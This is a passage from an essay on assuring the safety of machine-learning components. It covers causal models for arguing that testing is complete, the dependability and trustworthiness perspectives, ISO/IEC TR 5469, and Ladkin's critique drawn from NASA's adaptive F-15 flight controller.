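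The weakest claim in such an argument is often that the developers have considered everything relevant. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi (2026) propose supporting claims of completeness with causal models, which are diagrams of what influences what. In an invented example, rain, dusk, a dirty lens and a dark coat might all make a pedestrian harder to detect by reducing the contrast of the image. If six such factors with five values each affect the detector only through contrast and blur, engineers can test 100 combinations of contrast and blur (ten levels of each) instead of 15,625 combinations of the factors.

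Unlike a plain list of scenarios, the diagram can cover a cause that engineers never thought of, if it works through a mechanism they have already tested. Smoke from a barbecue, for example, also lowers contrast. This advantage depends on conditions affecting the detector only through contrast and blur. A mirror-clad building could show the detector a second pedestrian without changing either, and nothing in a diagram without reflections would reveal the omission. Engineers can test for such gaps by checking whether contrast and blur predict the detector's errors and investigating the errors they do not predict.

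### Can a learned component carry a safety function?

Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers need to understand critical components almost completely and that this is infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want the safety argument to depend on learned components as little as possible. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers gain confidence in the learned component itself through its data, analysis and tests. But they treat the two as ends of a spectrum and accept that many systems need both, as when a monitor for a self-driving car has to perceive the road.

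They also suggest making learned perception easier to check by having the system keep a model of its surroundings and predict its next sensor readings, instead of identifying objects afresh in every frame. A large prediction error would indicate that the model is wrong. This might have helped with the changing labels in Tempe, but it would give no warning if the system predicted an empty road and its sensors detected nothing unusual in the fog.

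ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for its successor, TS 22440, keeps the first two in scope.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects to how TR 5469 describes AI. TR 5469 separates a model, which holds the knowledge, from an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. It treats the algorithm as similar to a software library that existing safety methods can often handle. Ladkin's counterexample is a modified F-15 that NASA flew in the early 2000s. A neural network adjusted the controls so that the pilot could fly normally even after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. It sent commands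 to the controls instead of answering queries, and a wrong command could cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address such controllers.

He proposes asking whether a model is precise, accurate and traceable. A model is precise if questions in its field have definite answers, accurate if its answers match the real ones, and traceable if it can supply reasons for them. A network that looks for anomalies in medical scans may be accurate even though the question it addresses is vague. In his view, an adaptive flight controller has to be accurate on every input in its operating range, which amounts to adequate completeness.

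A defender of TR 5469 could reply that Ladkin misplaces the boundary between model and algorithm. If the trained weights are the model, and the code that multiplies them is the algorithm, the description fits the F-15 too. The code is then much like a library, and the weights contain everything specific to flying. The report gives predictions only as an example of an output, and Ladkin says he did not examine other kinds. TR 5469 also contains no mandatory requirements, although he answers that courts and other organisations treat such reports as evidence of good practice.

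This reply works reasonably well against the objection about architecture. It is less convincing for the F-15, whose network could keep learning in flight, so the weights in use might not be the ones engineers had checked. It also doesn't settle what evidence would be enough. The F-15 is a difficult case for the dependability perspective too, because its designers used a learned component for damage that an ordinary controller might not handle, and a monitor would have had no better controller to switch to. Ladkin quotes Nguyen and Jacklin, who wrote in 2010 that engineers verified such controllers over an "exhaustive state space" by Monte Carlo simulation. Because Monte Carlo simulation tests randomly chosen flight conditions, it can estimate how often the controller fails but cannot test every condition.
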